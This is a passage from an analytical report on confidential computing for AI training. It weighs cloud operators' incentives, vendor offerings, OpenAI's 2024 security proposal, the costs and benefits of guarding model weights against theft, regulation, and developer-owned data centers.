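None of this means a cloud company is likely to order a theft. Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon holds roughly 9 percent of Anthropic, so stealing from it would damage Amazon's own investment. Hindustan Times reports milder commercial worries, that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and terms and could favor their own models. But neither an ownership stake nor the cloud company's reputation does much to restrain a bribed administrator.

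A smaller developer has less bargaining power and probably can't demand its own cameras in the data hall or a list of approved processors, so protection that comes with the machine should be worth relatively more to it. Its model may also fit in a single protected server. But its weights are less likely to attract a foreign intelligence service, and it has less money to spend on a slower run.

### Operators that want to be unable to look

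CoreWeave rents out NVIDIA GPUs, and its customers include nine of the ten leading foundation-model providers. On October 21, 2026, it announced a "Zero Trust AI Framework" intended to keep itself out of its customers' chain of trust. It promised not to train on customers' data or weights, and pointed out that it is "not a competing model provider". Amazon, Google and Microsoft do provide models that compete with those of their customers.

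Operators have a commercial reason to offer confidential training, because a developer that distrusts them is more likely to rent machines whose memory they can't read. Operators without that access also have less to hand over when a government asks for data, and fewer employees to suspect after a leak.

CoreWeave can't yet claim to hide weights in memory from itself, because the only one of its framework's six parts that would do so is still planned. The company plans to support NVIDIA's enclaves on servers with eight Rubin GPUs, starting with selected dedicated machines. It expected to receive those servers in the last quarter of 2026.

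The rest of the framework lets customers hold their own storage keys, approve visits by support staff and verify the hardware. These controls are useful, but someone who took over the host could still read the weights during training. CoreWeave also encrypts its backbone network with MACsec, which protects customers against cable tapping but not against CoreWeave itself.

### Chip makers, governments and regulated firms

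Enclaves give customers a reason to buy NVIDIA's newest chips and help NVIDIA reach customers outside the public cloud. NVIDIA writes that companies that keep data on their own premises are often limited to open models or models they build themselves. If enclaves make the owner of a proprietary model willing to send the model to such a company, the company has to buy GPUs to run it.

Buyers also continue to depend on NVIDIA after the sale, because attestation relies on its certificates, reference values and revocation lists. This dependence could deter some developers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, Anthropic spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD partly to depend less on any one supplier. A key broker that accepted only NVIDIA's evidence would work against that goal.

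Governments and regulated firms want to use outside models without giving up their data. Pogorelec reports that customers are asking AI developers to put frontier models on infrastructure the customers control, including sovereign clouds, which stay within one country's legal borders. The customer could then copy the weights. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says the company's standard for releasing weights "protects the model from the customer".

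Several organizations could also use an enclave to train a model together. Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* describes how this might work. The training program and the data go into an enclave, the chip signs a hash of both, and the finished model carries the resulting certificate. Hospitals could pool patient records without showing them to each other, though the model might still repeat some of what it learned. Later users could check which data went into the model. Bursell, who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, the technology's industry group, gives no example of anyone training this way.

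### What is on sale

| Seller | Protected hardware | Chips in one protected group | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | H100 | 1 | On sale since 2024 |
| Google Cloud | H100 with Intel TDX | 1 | CENSUS tested it in 2025 |
| Google Cloud | TPU 8tx | Not published | "Coming soon" in November 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Rubin server | 8 | Planned |
| 0G | H100 or H200 | Not stated | Live, for inference |
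| Phala | GPUs, model not stated | Not stated | Live, for inference |

At 16 bytes per parameter, an H100 with 80 GB of memory could train a model of at most five billion parameters, about 1/200 the size of Kimi K2. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers can protect eight GPUs together, but renting the chip doesn't guarantee access to that mode, so a developer has to ask each cloud company whether it supports it. The largest clusters that developers rent have hundreds of thousands of chips, and no operator appears to advertise enclaves near that scale.

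Confidential inference is much further along than confidential training. *Confidential AI Protects Data and Models Across Clouds*, by Yeluri and Rao (2023), called it the most typical use of confidential AI. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as running it in production. 0G (2026) sells inference on other people's machines and promises that the machines' owners can't read the prompts. OLLM (2025) resells access to Phala's protected models and claims a slowdown of 0.5 to 5 percent, but this figure comes from a seller and covers only inference.

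Confidential inference is easier to sell than confidential training, partly because a model can often run on one server, which avoids the slow path between servers. It also protects the prompts of customers who are willing to pay for privacy, whereas confidential pre-training usually protects only the developer.

Fine-tuning falls between the two. The cheaper methods leave the original weights fixed and train a small number of extra ones, so most of the model needs 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. A 500-billion-parameter model would take up 1 TB, which would leave almost a third of the memory free on an eight-GPU Blackwell server. The same server could pre-train a model of only about 90 billion parameters. Companies that fine-tune a model on their own records also have private data to protect. They will probably be the first paying customers for confidential training, but the best public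 evidence so far is Asad and Grunseid's speed test, not a customer's model.

Surveys can make the adoption of confidential training look more advanced than it is. VentureBeat cites one by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, in which 18 percent of organizations had confidential computing in production and 57 percent were running pilots. The question covered confidential computing in general, so the answers reveal little about its use on GPUs and even less about its use in training. In the same survey, 84 percent reported difficulty validating attestation.

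### OpenAI's 2024 proposal

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) was an early request by a leading developer for this protection. The post listed six security measures, beginning with trusted computing on AI accelerators. OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine and weights that stayed encrypted until they reached the GPU. It also wanted to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that a thief with other hardware couldn't decrypt them. Another measure was to keep weights away from unauthorized cloud engineers and data center technicians.

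OpenAI described confidential computing for GPUs as "still nascent" and expected it to have flaws, as the CPU versions had. The company called for investment so that the technology could reach the necessary scale and speed.

The following month, OpenAI described how it secures its training supercomputers. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists identity checks, restricted permissions, separated networks and key management, built on Microsoft's Azure. Those controls limit who can log in, but none hides memory from the host.

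NVIDIA has since built much of what OpenAI asked for, at least within one server. OpenAI has also set up a Trusted Computing and Cryptography team, which its job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes as handling everything from boot measurements to confidential computing on GPUs. The person hired would help design secure chips. In TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, OpenAI's hardware chief again asks for secure execution in processors and accelerators. OpenAI now has its own chip, Jalapeño, but it is for inference, and Friar discusses its speed and energy use without mentioning an enclave.

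The clearest result so far protects the data of OpenAI's customers. According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), Sam Altman announced on November 25, 2026 that OpenAI was testing Private Inference, which processes companies' prompts and the model's answers in isolated hardware. Only a few customers can use it, and OpenAI has set no date for a wider launch. Two and a half years after the proposal, OpenAI does not appear to have said that it trains any model in such hardware.

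### Who pays and who benefits

Slower training and harder debugging fall entirely on the developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If enclaves had made all of that work take 10 to 13 percent longer, it would have cost about $590 million to $770 million more. Anthropic wouldn't need to protect most of that work, so the added cost would be smaller. But the company has more demand for computing power than it can meet, so any GPUs it used to make up for the slowdown would have to come from paying customers or other research.

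Part of the harm from a theft would fall on people other than the developer, for example if the thief used the model for cyberattacks. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $4.5 billion. An enclave that made theft 5 percentage points less likely would reduce the expected loss by $250 million, but only $25 million of that would be the developer's. On the $500 million training run considered earlier, the enclave would cost the developer at least $50 million, so the developer would expect to lose money by buying it even though society as a whole would benefit.

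Investors might narrow that gap. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus warns of theft by states and by insiders, including people hired under a false identity. Shareholders can ask what a company has done about a risk it has disclosed, though they would still care mainly about the company's losses rather than the public's.

Much of the favorable evidence comes from sellers and their trade group. VentureBeat argues that hardware encryption changes the finances of a training run that costs $50 million or $500 million, but it doesn't account for the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown, but they also work for a seller. Developers' purchases are better evidence of how much they value the protection, and so far no developer has announced a purchase for pre-training. Developers might keep their defenses secret, so the lack of announcements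 is only moderate evidence that nobody uses enclaves for pre-training.

### Laws, procurement and insurance

A law could make developers take the wider harm into account, but no law appears to require enclaves for training AI models. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* states that regulation requires confidential computing in many cases, but it doesn't name any specific rule.

GitLab (2026), which sells coding software that works with a confidential inference service, lists four reasons for its European customers to want protected inference: the EU's data protection law; NIS2, an EU law on cybersecurity in critical sectors; DORA, an EU law on the resilience of financial firms; and C5, a German security standard that public buyers use for cloud services. It does not present any of them as requiring an enclave.

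The technical standards under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) come closest to requiring enclaves. Financial firms must encrypt data in use where necessary, or else process it in a separated and protected environment. An enclave is one way to comply, but a bank could also use its own isolated machines. The rule also applies to the bank's data, so it doesn't require an AI developer to hide its weights from a cloud company.

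No public procurement rule or insurer appears to require confidential training. An insurer that covered the theft of weights would have a reason to, since it would pay for part of the loss, but it would first need a rough estimate of how much an enclave reduces the risk.

### Building instead of renting

A developer that doesn't trust its cloud provider can also move to data centers built for its own use. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment with Fluidstack in custom-built data centers in Texas and New York (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI has its own data center project, Camellia, in Georgia.

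Anthropic's newer plan, Anthropic Direct, is meant to reduce its dependence on suppliers that compete with it. According to UA.News, outside partners will provide the land and power and operate the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The partners' staff would therefore still work inside the data centers.

| Threat | Developer owns and staffs the site | Partner runs the building, developer controls the software |
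|---|---|---|
| A rival's administrators read memory | Removed | Removed, if the partner isn't a rival |
| A bribed technician attaches a device | Remains, but the developer vets the technician | Remains |
| An outsider breaks into the host software | Remains | Remains |
| A dishonest engineer changes the training code | Remains | Remains |
| A government orders access | The order goes to the developer | The partner may receive a secret order |

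Ownership removes the conflict of interest completely and lets the developer choose its own guards, which makes the attacks on the memory bus harder. But the insider risk now comes from the developer's staff instead of the operator's, and an intruder who takes over the host can still read every GPU. The developer also takes on security work that large cloud companies have done for many years, and may do it worse at first.

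Developers are building their own computing capacity mainly because they can't rent enough and don't want to depend on competitors. Security alone would rarely justify the cost. Anthropic's payments under a single five-year lease for its new strategy come to $125.2 billion before interest.

A developer with its own data center can still use enclaves. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal seems to suit the arrangement Anthropic plans with its partners, but Anthropic has not said whether it will use Confidential Bare Metal.
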